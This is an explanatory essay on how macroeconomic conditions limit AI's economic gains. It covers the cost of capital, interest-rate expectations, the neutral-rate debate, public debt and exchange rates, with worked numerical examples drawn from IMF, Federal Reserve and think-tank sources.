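# How Macroeconomic Conditions and Geopolitics May Limit the Economic Effects of AI

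## The argument and the economics behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise a country's output in two ways. Companies spend heavily to build it, and that spending counts towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Firms then use AI, and where it helps people do more in an hour, the same workforce can produce more. Economists disagree about the size of the second gain and about how far both gains depend on things that have little to do with the technology, such as the price of credit, the value of a currency, a war that cuts off energy, or a government that blocks chip sales.

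One side holds that macroeconomic and geopolitical conditions limit how much an economy gains from AI. On this view, poor conditions delay the gains, reduce them or shift them elsewhere, while good conditions let the economy realize them. The other side expects sufficiently advanced AI to add so much output that interest rates and trade disputes would hardly matter.

### The case for a bound

*AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevão, 2026) starts from the point that much of the cost of AI comes well before the returns. Marcello Estevão, chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, wrote the article for *Finance and Development*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Social media and online shopping spread over networks that already existed. AI is more like electricity, which needed continuing investment in grids and equipment,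 and Estevão cites estimates that data centres worldwide will cost $6.7 trillion by 2030. Power shortages could slow AI's diffusion (its spread from developers to the firms and countries that use it) and keep inflation higher. Even if there is enough power, Estevão expects broad gains only after years of spending on skills and management. If use stays confined to specialised firms and the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that build and finance most of the computing capacity, returns may soon level off and leave the economy exposed when the building boom ends.

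Patterson and Thakker (2025), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, concentrate on finance in *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?* Their example is the inflation of 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate by 5 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. American share prices fell by 9%, and those of the chip designer Nvidia by 36%, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 lifted the market. Higher rates can clearly reduce hyperscaler investment, but the effect does not look very powerful in this example, because by Patterson and Thakker's own account an exceptionally steep rise in rates reduced that investment only modestly.

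Patterson and Thakker also expected American growth in 2026 to fall short of the 1.7% that forecasters then predicted. The IMF now expects 2.3%, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The higher forecast is weak evidence against the bound itself, because Patterson and Thakker worried mainly that job losses would make consumers cautious.

The argument is strongest when its parts are combined. A company has to raise the money for a data centre years before it can be sure of the return, so high interest rates stop projects that would have been profitable at lower ones. A weak currency or a tariff raises the price of the hardware. A firm that is losing customers puts off the retraining and reorganisation it needs to gain much from AI, however capable the models are. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi,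 de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on an expert workshop, similarly concludes that gains will be "delayed or concentrated among organizations with higher readiness". However, the obstacles it stresses are unclear regulation, inertia and distrust of the models, which low interest rates would not remove.

### Strong and weak macro environments

A country has a strong macroeconomic environment when it grows steadily with low inflation, firms can borrow affordably, the currency is stable, trade is open and supplies are secure. A weak environment has several problems at once: high inflation, costly credit, falling asset prices, an unstable currency, war or trade barriers. One problem alone does not make the environment weak, since a country can grow well for years with high tariffs.

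Most of the signs appear in published figures, though some need careful interpretation. The interest rate that matters for investment is the real rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If prices are expected to rise by 4%, a 6% loan has a real rate of about 2%. Financial conditions describe how easily and cheaply firms and households can raise money. Economists judge them from interest rates, share prices and credit spreads, which are the extra interest companies pay compared with a safe government. For currencies, the useful measure is the real exchange rate, which compares the prices of two countries' goods in the same currency.

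The IMF (2026) modelled such a deterioration in its April *World Economic Outlook*, using a scenario with a longer war in the Middle East. In that scenario, oil costs 80% more than in the earlier forecast. Expected inflation for the coming year rises by 0.5 percentage points in rich countries and by 0.9 points in emerging markets other than China. The premium that companies pay to borrow rises by 0.5 points in rich countries and by 1 point in those emerging markets. The same shock therefore weakens the economic environment much more in some places than in others, and a falling currency then makes imported fuel and food even more expensive.

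A country can therefore be in one environment while the world is in the other. By October 2026, 32 economies accounted for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The best performers had little exposure to the war's energy shock and a large role in making AI hardware. Energy importers outside that supply chain, many of them poor, faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. World growth of 3.1% describes neither group well. The difference between national and global conditions matters for AI because its supply chain crosses many borders. Firms in calm, prosperous countries still need chips from Taiwan, and firms can rent an American model over the internet even when their own country is in trouble.

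### Later, smaller or elsewhere

People who call AI's gains "bounded" may mean that the gains will arrive later, be permanently smaller, or go to other countries and firms. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Limited electricity supply, for example, could delay AI's economic effects. By 2025, developers had proposed American data centres that would need 134 gigawatts, while utilities had publicly committed to supplying 64, according to figures that Patterson and Thakker cite. If the utilities eventually build the missing capacity, the country loses only some years of AI use.

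A permanent loss needs a lasting cause. Reshoring, which means moving production back to the home country, often with subsidies or tariffs, could be such a cause. If chips from the new factories cost more than imported ones for as long as the policy lasts, firms buy fewer chips each year than they otherwise would and never make up the shortfall.

Europe illustrates the third meaning. S&P Global's *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Economic Outlook* (2026) describes how high energy prices, economic uncertainty and scarce venture capital have held back AI investment there. Large American organisations appear to account for much of the investment that remains. European firms may still use AI, but more of the profit from supplying it goes abroad. Governments can also redirect gains deliberately through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or technology to other countries or require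 a licence for it. CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners*, adapted from a 2026 book chapter by Patterson, applies the point to the leaders in AI development, the United States and China. Either could lose out economically if a rival withheld a critical input, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI more widely than the United States does.

The size of the loss depends on whether AI's gains are delayed, reduced or moved abroad. Suppose that AI would raise output by 10% from today onwards. A five-year delay would reduce total output by half a year's worth. Permanently reducing the gain from 10% to 7% would lower output by only 3% each year, but after seventeen years the accumulated loss would exceed the loss from the delay, and it would keep growing. (This calculation ignores underlying growth and the lower value that people place on distant income.) If the gains move abroad,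 the world as a whole may lose nothing.

### AI investment and AI productivity

AI investment is spending on data centres, chips, power supply and software for AI. It raises demand immediately, because builders, electricians and chip makers get paid whether or not the finished data centre proves useful. AI productivity is the extra output that firms get from using AI, which usually comes later and raises what the economy can supply.

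So far the effect on demand is much easier to find. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates it with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. American firms imported most of that equipment, and because those imports, worth about 1% of GDP, don't count towards GDP, the build-out alone raised it by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and readier to spend, brings the figure to about 0.6%. Furman left productivity out of the simulation because he considered the signs of a gain small and debatable. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, agrees that AI has so far added more to demand than to productive capacity, and describes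 the present stage as "building the machine".

A shock can reduce investment in AI without reducing the productivity gains from using it. A rise in interest rates or a fall in share prices can stop a planned data centre from being built, but an accountant who saves an hour a day with an existing model will go on saving it. A recession may even push some firms to adopt AI faster in order to cut costs. Other obstacles, such as a skills shortage, hold back productivity while construction continues. In a European Central Bank survey of late 2025, which CFR summarises, only 7% of firms used AI significantly, and firms most often named a lack of skills as the main barrier to wider use. However, AI needs computing power each time someone uses it, so a long enough collapse in investment would eventually leave users short of capacity.

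### The arithmetic of growth

Economists break growth into its sources with a method called growth accounting:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours worked) + growth of total factor productivity

Capital means machines, buildings and software. The capital and labour shares are roughly the parts of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain.

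In a hypothetical economy, capital receives one third of income and labour two thirds. Capital grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 0.6% and total factor productivity by 0.6%. Capital therefore contributes 1.0 percentage point to annual output growth, hours worked 0.4 and total factor productivity 0.6, for a total of 2%. Output per hour, or labour productivity, grows by 1.4%, slightly below the 1.6% a year that the United States has averaged since 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). The American average from 1947 to 2007 was 2.3%.

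If AI adds half a percentage point to total factor productivity growth, economic growth rises from 2% to 2.5%. But if expensive credit also halves capital growth from 3% to 1.5%, capital contributes half a point less to economic growth. The economy then grows at 2%, the same rate as without AI, even though AI has delivered the full productivity gain.

Credit affects the capital term through the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money they provide. A machine's user cost is the required return on its price plus the value it loses in a year. If investors require 10%, a $100 server that loses $25 of its value in a year has to earn $35 that year to be worth buying.

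The sum leaves out one complication, the bottleneck: an input or task that limits total output however plentiful everything else becomes. Patterson and Mallaby, in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a podcast of August 2026, discuss a bank whose programmers write twice as much code with AI while managers approve it at the old pace. The bank as a whole might gain 10%, in Sebastian Mallaby's purely illustrative figure. How severe a bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below one, the scarce input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with code and approvals equally important, output is

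output = 1 ÷ (0.5/code + 0.5/approvals)

where both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by a third. Ten times as much code raises it by 82%, and no quantity of code can do more than double it while approvals stay where they are. The same holds if the scarce input is electricity or imported chips, and here a weak macro environment can do the most damage. As AI makes other things plentiful, an economy depends more and more on the few inputs that a war or an embargo can cut off.

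### Why the argument is hard to test

Comparing strong and weak economies to see which gain more from AI can mislead, because AI spending is part of what makes an economy look strong. According to the IMF, strong AI investment is the main reason world growth has held above 3% in 2026 despite the war (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). A researcher who finds that growing economies have more AI may have counted the same data centres as both AI and growth.

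The size of the problem is disputed. Estevão writes that American GDP would have been "markedly weaker" without AI. Furman's simulation, which subtracts the imported equipment, suggests a much smaller difference and is the better guide for the United States. The double counting is likely to be worse in Taiwan or South Korea, which export the hardware.

AI spending can also cause signs of economic weakness. Companies building data centres compete with other borrowers and push up the price of steel, power and memory chips, which gives central banks a reason to keep interest rates high. Furman calculates that American private investment outside data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Barhoumi and colleagues add that real interest rates can rise as soon as investors expect faster growth from AI, before productivity improves. High interest rates may therefore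 be a result of the AI boom rather than an outside limit on it. More convincing evidence of outside limits comes from shocks that AI did not cause, such as the closure of a shipping route, or from models that remove AI spending and recalculate the rest.

### The opposing claim

Several people who build AI expect its effect on growth to far outweigh all of this. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects their predictions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. The reasoning is sound in theory. Each additional machine normally adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If AI can do people's work too, that limit disappears, and growth can lead to more growth. In the example above, if AI added ten percentage points to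 productivity growth, the economy would grow by 11.5% with costly credit and by 12% without it, a difference few people would notice.

Patterson and Thakker allow for this by excluding an unexpected breakthrough from their forecast, so the two sides disagree mainly about the size and timing of the gains. Ben Moll and Alex Imas are optimistic about the technology but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% is more reasonable, and growth of 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several assumptions to hold at once. One is that firms invest enough to produce the extra output and that someone can afford to buy it, which depends partly on the macroeconomic environment.

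## How the cost of capital limits investment in AI

The cost of capital rises when interest rates rise or when investors worry more about losing their money. This makes every investment more expensive, but the effect is much smaller for chips than for buildings or power plants.

### Chips, buildings and power plants

As a formula, the user cost of an asset is

user cost = price × (required return + share of value lost in a year)

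The required return here is the return after inflation. The loss of value includes losses from wear and, for chips, from the release of better ones.

When investors require a higher return, the cost of using chips rises by a smaller percentage than the cost of using buildings. Most of the cost of using chips is their loss of value, which stays the same whatever the interest rate. Suppose chips lose 25% of their value a year. If investors require a return of 4%, $100 of chips cost $29 a year to use. If they require 7%, the same chips cost $32, about a tenth more. A building that loses only 3% of its value a year costs $7 per $100 at the lower return and $10 at the higher one, an increase of over two-fifths.

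In the simplest textbook model, the stock of an asset that firms want is inversely proportional to its user cost. A rise in the required return from 4% to 7% would then reduce the stock of chips that firms want by 9% and the stock of buildings by 30%. Actual firms may respond less, but expensive credit should still reduce investment in housing, power plants and electricity grids more than investment in chips.

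AI needs both chips and power, so the chips' low sensitivity to the cost of capital protects it only partly. If 60% of the money for a data centre goes on chips and 40% on buildings and power equipment, and each loses value at the same rate as before, the rise to 7% increases the data centre's overall user cost by 15%. Often a separate company has to build the power station, and that company faces the larger increase. Expensive credit could therefore limit AI by causing a shortage of electricity, even while technology companies can still afford chips.

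Orders for chips can nevertheless fall quickly. A firm that keeps $100 of chips in use buys $25 of new ones each year as replacements. If it wants 9% fewer chips in use, it buys only about $16 that year, over a third less than usual, and then about $23 a year. A rise in rates could thus sharply reduce chip makers' sales while hardly changing the long-run number of chips in use. Buildings wear out more slowly, so a landlord who wanted 30% less building space would have to go almost twelve years without any construction.

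### How much revenue AI equipment needs

The same formula gives the revenue that AI equipment has to bring in. As an illustration, take $800 billion of installed equipment. This is close to one year's spending by the largest buyers: according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. Assume that the equipment loses 25% of its value a year, that investors require 8%, and that 60% of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. The owners then break even at

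$800 billion × (0.08 + 0.25) ÷ 0.60 = $440 billion a year

If investors require 11% instead of 8%, the necessary revenue rises by 9%, to $480 billion. That is a lot of money, but some other plausible errors would have a larger effect. At a required return of 8%, a margin of 50% instead of 60% would raise the necessary revenue to $528 billion. With the margin still at 60%, it would be $573 billion if the equipment lost 35% of its value a year instead of 25%. Companies that are confident about their customers can therefore keep building when rates rise, which fits Patterson and Thakker's account of the modest effect in 2022 and 2023.

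Higher interest rates hurt a company more when its revenue comes late. If a company falls $100 short this year, it must earn an extra $126 three years later to make up for it when investors require an 8% return, or $137 when they require 11%. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. High interest rates reduce how long such firms can wait for customers.

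### Share prices, loans and customers' budgets

Interest rates also affect investment through share prices. The higher a company's share price, the fewer shares it needs to raise a given sum, pay staff or buy other firms. When rates rise, profits far in the future lose the most value. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $68 today at a required return of 4%, but $51 at 7%. An AI developer that expects most of its profits in the 2030s is therefore much more exposed to rising rates than a company that can pay for data centres out of this year's earnings.

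Lenders may also refuse to lend, whatever the interest rate. They usually want collateral, something they can sell if the borrower fails to pay, and chips make poor collateral because they lose value quickly. Suppose that a lender lends $70 against $100 of chips, with the whole loan due after two years, and that the chips are then worth $56. A new lender who also lends 70% of their value would offer only $39, and the borrower would have to find the other $31 in cash. While credit is plentiful, lenders may accept other security or trust the company's prospects. If they stop, a borrower that could easily pay the interest may still go bankrupt when the loan falls due.

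The firms that use AI can also run short of money. Many pay for it by subscription, so they need little capital to start, but larger gains require them to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Horwich describes research on earlier technologies in which measured productivity fell at first, because firms were paying for such changes, and rose later. Firms have to pay for much of the change out of profits, because a bank cannot seize and resell a better-trained workforce if a loan goes unpaid. When sales fall, they have less to spend, and data centre owners lose some of the revenue they need to break even.

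### Automation in recessions

Recessions might speed up automation rather than delay it. A firm with falling sales is under pressure to cut its wage bill, and it loses less output than usual if it interrupts work to reorganise. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that most of the American decline in routine jobs such as clerical and assembly work since the 1980s took place around recessions. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) found that after the recession of 2007–09, employers in the worst-hit American cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements the most, and kept them higher until at least 2015. Firms that raised their requirements more also tended to invest more in equipment.

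Other research finds, by contrast, that firms spend less on technology as a whole when demand falls. *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019) estimates a model of the American economy in which firms choose how much to spend on developing and adopting new technology. It attributes a significant part of the slow productivity growth after 2007–09 to a drop in this spending.

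These findings are compatible because a recession encourages firms to replace staff with technology that is already cheap and proven, but discourages expensive projects that pay off years later. An AI subscription that does routine office work is technology of the first kind, so a recession could well speed up its use. However, the country gains less than the firm if the people who lose their jobs cannot find others. A recession also makes it harder to raise money for the next generation of data centres.

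### Why expecting fast growth may raise interest rates

So far, interest rates have come from outside the AI industry. But people who expect AI to make them rich may change interest rates years before it does so. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base this argument on the way people spread spending over their lives. Someone who expects a much higher income later has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people behave this way, borrowers compete for fewer savings, and interest rates rise. Basic models express this with the Ramsey rule:

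real interest rate = impatience + coefficient × growth of consumption per person

The real interest rate can be estimated as impatience plus the growth rate multiplied by a coefficient. Impatience is the extra weight people give to the present simply because it is the present. The coefficient measures how quickly an additional dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, a benchmark for AI as important as the industrial revolution, gives 31%. A belief that AI might kill everyone would also raise interest rates, because people who don't expect to survive have no reason to save.

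Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, using surveys that cover 89 countries. When expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average (the coefficients average 0.53). The link is consistent but weak, since changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. They excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because these were probably noise. Their evidence therefore comes from small changes and cannot confirm what would happen if people expected growth of 30%.

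The coefficient of 0.53 is more useful for moderate increases in expected growth. If investors came to expect growth of 4.7% instead of 2%, in line with Moll and Imas's more reasonable case, it implies that real rates would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. In the earlier example, this would raise the user cost of chips by 5% and the user cost of a building by 20%.

The argument can also be used to infer what investors believe about AI. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term real rates that either AI on this scale was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin repeated the inference in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), but applied it only to extreme growth. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% when the podcast was recorded. Halperin thinks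 an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. Low real rates are therefore little help in judging whether investors expect the moderate gains that most economists discuss.

### Objections to the Ramsey argument

Chow and colleagues discuss several exceptions. If AI brings entirely new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, rich people may value an extra dollar almost as much as poorer people do now, and they would keep saving. People would also keep saving if they cared only about how their spending compares with other people's, since growth that lifts everyone leaves those comparisons unchanged.

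Uncertainty can also reduce interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a standard version of the rule, uncertainty lowers the real rate by half the squared coefficient times the variance of growth. With a coefficient of 2, an increase in the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the real rate by almost 2 percentage points. That could cancel the effect of moderate optimism about growth, but not that of an expected growth rate of 30%.

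A more serious objection concerns who owns the AI. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. In such models, wealth shifts towards owners of risky assets, while holders of safe bonds may expect to consume less and so want to save more.

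Even then, with a safe rate near zero and a premium of 20%, shareholders in AI firms would require a return of about 20%. At that return, the $800 billion of equipment in the illustration would need to bring in $600 billion of revenue a year. The interest rate on government bonds can therefore be a poor guide to AI firms' cost of capital.

Bond prices give little support to the simple version of the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around the release of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasts on the website Metaculus shifting toward an earlier arrival of general AI. The evidence is stronger for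 the three weeks before and after a release than for longer periods.

Investors may have concluded that consumption would grow more slowly, but Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations that allow for faster growth. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households, which save much of their income. Or investors may expect higher tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

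### The Federal Reserve's debate about the neutral rate

Central bankers discuss the same problem in terms of the neutral rate, the real interest rate consistent with full employment and 2% inflation. If AI raises the neutral rate, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) has to set a higher interest rate just to keep inflation steady. Nobody can observe the neutral rate, and estimates differ widely, as the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) explains.

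Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, argued in 2026 that AI would raise the rate, because firms would invest more and households would save less. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said in February that AI investment might already be raising it, according to a table of officials' remarks by Yardeni Research (2026). By contrast, Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and the former governor Stephen Miran expect AI to increase what the economy can produce so much that the Fed can keep rates lower without causing inflation.

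In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether news about AI had raised the neutral rate. They took four estimates of the rate, based on daily prices of inflation-linked bonds, and added up the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI announcements. The estimates rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points from their lowest points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the AI announcements. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

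This is good evidence that AI did not start the rise, much of which came before the release of ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence against Barr and Kashkari, because a three-day window around a model's release does not capture a company's later decision to borrow billions for data centres, and investors may learn more about such plans from earnings reports. Christensen and Rudebusch also looked for signs of Warsh's explanation, such as lower inflation forecasts, and found none.

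Horwich reports that data centre investment by five large companies may approach $1 trillion by 2027. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compares this with total American private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Such a surge would normally raise interest rates considerably, but weaker housing investment has kept private investment roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. McKay's colleague Cristina Arellano adds that the technology sector produces about 15% of American output but accounts for only 7% of consumption, so its growth puts less pressure on the neutral rate than growth in consumer goods would.

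The Minneapolis economists also doubt that households behave as the Ramsey rule assumes. McKay thinks few people connect a richer economy with higher income for themselves. The effect of share prices on consumption is easier to see. McKay estimates that the rise in shares since the release of ChatGPT adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to yearly consumption. That is more than the roughly 0.3% in Furman's simulation, partly because McKay counts the whole rise in the market. Arellano expects AI to raise the neutral rate in the short and medium run, but the effect so far looks moderate.

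Warsh may still be right about the longer run if AI makes production much cheaper, but for the next year or two the case for higher rates is stronger. Cheaper production should show up early in software prices, but these have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived, partly because hardware is expensive. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Fed officials increasingly regarded the AI boom as a lasting source of inflation, and investors saw a possible rate rise in December. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, also said in November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

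### Crowding out and public debt

When AI companies compete with other borrowers for savings, some of the others give up their plans, which economists call crowding out. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Fed cuts might not lead to lower mortgage rates* (2025), Kashkari warned home buyers that the money going into AI leaves less for housing. The user cost formula explains why housing investment would fall first. A data centre owner who expects high profits can absorb a 10% rise in the user cost of chips, while a 40% rise in the user cost of a house deters many buyers.

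American figures fit this pattern, including Furman's calculation that investment outside data centres fell. They don't show how much of that fall AI caused, because the Fed had already raised rates to fight the inflation of 2022. If the Fed raises rates again because of the AI boom, home building will probably slow more than chip purchases. AI investment can then remain high while almost everyone else who needs to borrow faces poor conditions.

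Governments with large debts are also vulnerable. Leaving aside new borrowing for other purposes, public debt as a share of GDP changes each year by roughly

(real interest rate − economic growth) × debt as a share of GDP

A government that owes 100% of GDP can keep its debt stable relative to GDP if the real interest rate and growth are both 2%. If optimism about AI raises the real rate to 3.5% and the country still grows at 2%, its debt rises by about 1.5% of GDP a year unless it raises taxes or cuts spending. If AI also raises the country's growth to 4%, its debt shrinks relative to GDP.

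The danger is greatest for countries that pay higher interest rates without getting faster growth from AI. Investors move money between countries, so expectations about American AI can raise rates in Europe too. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that European governments could face higher rates without the growth if their firms adopt AI late. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that rates can rise before growth does, so even a country that eventually gains may have trouble. A government that has borrowed for fifteen years can wait longer for the growth than one that must refinance most of its debt within two years and will soon pay the higher rate.

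## How exchange rates change who gains from AI

Firms outside the United States have to consider the exchange rate as well as the interest rate. American companies design most AI chips, own the largest cloud services (which rent out computing power over the internet) and sell many of the leading models. They largely set their prices in dollars, so a firm that earns yen or pesos pays more for the same AI whenever its currency falls against the dollar.

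### What a weaker currency costs AI users

The local price of AI is its dollar price multiplied by the amount of local currency needed to buy a dollar. If a currency loses a share *d* of its value against the dollar, the local price rises by

1 ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1

A 15% fall makes anything priced in dollars about 18% more expensive, and a 30% fall makes it 43% more expensive.

Some users pay the increase sooner than others. A firm that pays a dollar price for each use of a model pays more on its next bill. A firm with a one-year contract in its own currency pays nothing extra until the contract ends. A firm that owns its servers pays more only when it replaces them.

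For many office users, the extra cost is small. If a firm spends 2% of its budget on AI, a 15% fall in the currency raises its total costs by less than 0.4%. The effect is larger where wages are low. A $30 monthly subscription is less than 1% of a monthly salary of $4,000, but it is 10% of a salary of $300, and almost 12% after the currency falls.

Data centre owners are much more exposed. If the owner of the data centre in the previous section imports the chips and buys everything else at home, a 15% fall in the currency raises the data centre's user cost by 15%, as much as the rise in the required return from 4% to 7% did.

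The cost is higher still if the owner expects the currency to recover. Suppose one unit of local currency used to buy one dollar, so a $100 server cost 100 units and costs 118 after the 15% fall. A year later the server is worth $75, which is 88 units if the exchange rate has not changed but only 75 if the currency has recovered. Including the 4% return, a year's use costs 34 units in the first case and 47 in the second, compared with 29 before the fall. A firm that thinks the fall is temporary therefore has good reason to wait or to rent computing power instead.

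A stronger currency cuts these costs. *Stronger won trims Korea's 2027 foreign currency spending budget by $513 mil* (Jun, 2026) reports that South Korean lawmakers lowered the exchange rate assumed in the 2027 budget from 1,490 to 1,360 won per dollar. This reduced planned foreign-currency spending by 677 billion won, mostly on military equipment and parts. The same change in the exchange rate would save a Korean company about 9% on imported AI servers.

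### Who gains when a currency falls

Exporters earn more in their own currency when it falls. Suppose two firms each have revenue of 100, spend 60 on local wages and 20 on AI priced in dollars, and make a profit of 20. One sells at home and the other sells abroad in dollars. If the currency falls 15%, the domestic firm's profit drops to 16.5, while the exporter's rises to 34. A country with many exporters of software or office services might even adopt AI faster after its currency falls, because those firms have more money to spend on it. The advantage shrinks if local wages rise or competitors' currencies fall too.

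When the dollar rises, AI developers outside the United States gain less than other exporters if most of their costs are for computing power priced in dollars. American developers that charge in dollars may lose customers abroad because their products become more expensive there, while those that charge in euros receive fewer dollars from each customer.

A weaker currency may also benefit foreign investors, because land, construction and local staff become cheaper for them. If 40% of a data centre's cost is local, a 15% fall in the currency lowers its total cost in dollars by 6%. A weak currency can therefore attract data centres to a country while making it harder for local companies to own them.

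### Capital flows and the American deficit

AI can itself move exchange rates, most directly through investment from abroad. Foreigners who want to buy shares in American AI companies need dollars, and their demand raises the dollar's value. American exports then become more expensive and imports cheaper, which widens the current account deficit. The current account is roughly what a country earns from the rest of the world through trade and investments, minus what it pays. By definition,

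current account balance = national saving − national investment

If AI raises American investment by 1% of GDP and saving stays the same, the current account deficit grows by 1% of GDP and foreigners finance the extra investment.

In April 2026 the IMF predicted that technology investment would keep attracting capital to the United States even after that investment slowed. It expected the deficit to stay wider than in the decade before the pandemic, because people made richer by the boom would spend more and high returns would keep foreign money coming in. Higher productivity could also improve the trade balance by helping American companies sell more technology services abroad, but the IMF expected this effect to be weaker.

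This reasoning is plausible, but AI is only one cause of the deficit. The IMF also blames large American government deficits and China's reliance on exports. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026), a commentary from a central banking think tank, attributes the dollar's overvaluation to government deficits and the appeal of American financial markets. The IMF's *2026 External Sector Report* (2026), which assesses 30 large economies, found that excessive surpluses and deficits grew in 2025, mainly because of China and the United States.

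Capital inflows don't always raise the dollar much. If an American company sells $1 billion of shares to foreigners and spends the money on Taiwanese servers, the purchase sends that $1 billion back abroad. The effect on the dollar then depends on whether the Taiwanese supplier keeps its dollars or exchanges them for another currency.

### Faster productivity growth and the real exchange rate

Over a longer period, AI may raise a country's real exchange rate by making its exporters more productive. This is called the Balassa–Samuelson effect, which Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson each described in 1964. Suppose AI helps a country's factory workers produce more goods for export. The world market sets the price of those goods, so factories can afford higher wages. Barbers could take factory jobs, so their employers have to pay them more too. A haircut takes as long as before, so its price rises.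 The country becomes more expensive compared with others, through either higher inflation or a stronger currency.

If nothing changes abroad, the yearly rise in the real exchange rate is roughly

share of non-traded goods and services in spending × (productivity growth in the traded sector − productivity growth in the non-traded sector)

If the non-traded share is 60%, and productivity grows by 4% a year in the traded sector and 1% in the non-traded sector, the real exchange rate rises by 1.8% a year.

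AI could also lower a country's real exchange rate, because much of the work it can do, such as legal advice, teaching and administration, serves local customers. If productivity grows by 3% a year in such services and 1% a year among exporters, the real exchange rate falls by 1.2% a year. The effect also depends on exporters competing for workers. Chip makers and AI developers employ few people for their size, so they may have little influence on a barber's wages.

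The effect is too slow to explain the large currency movements of 2026. At 1.8% a year, the real exchange rate would take about nine years to rise by 18%, which is how much the won gained against the dollar in five months.

### The dollar's fall and recovery

The dollar fell in 2025 even though American companies were investing heavily in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Dollar climbs on Fed rate hike expectations, safe-haven boost* (2026), the dollar index, which measures the dollar against a group of major currencies, had risen nearly 7% during 2026 to 105.03 on 3 December, its highest level since early March 2025. These figures imply that the index fell from about 105 to about 98 between early March and the end of 2025.

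In April 2025, American shares, government bonds and the dollar all fell after the US government announced new tariffs. The Banque de France (2026) found that foreigners remained net buyers of American assets, apart from a small, temporary drop in inflows that month, although many observers had feared they would withdraw their money.

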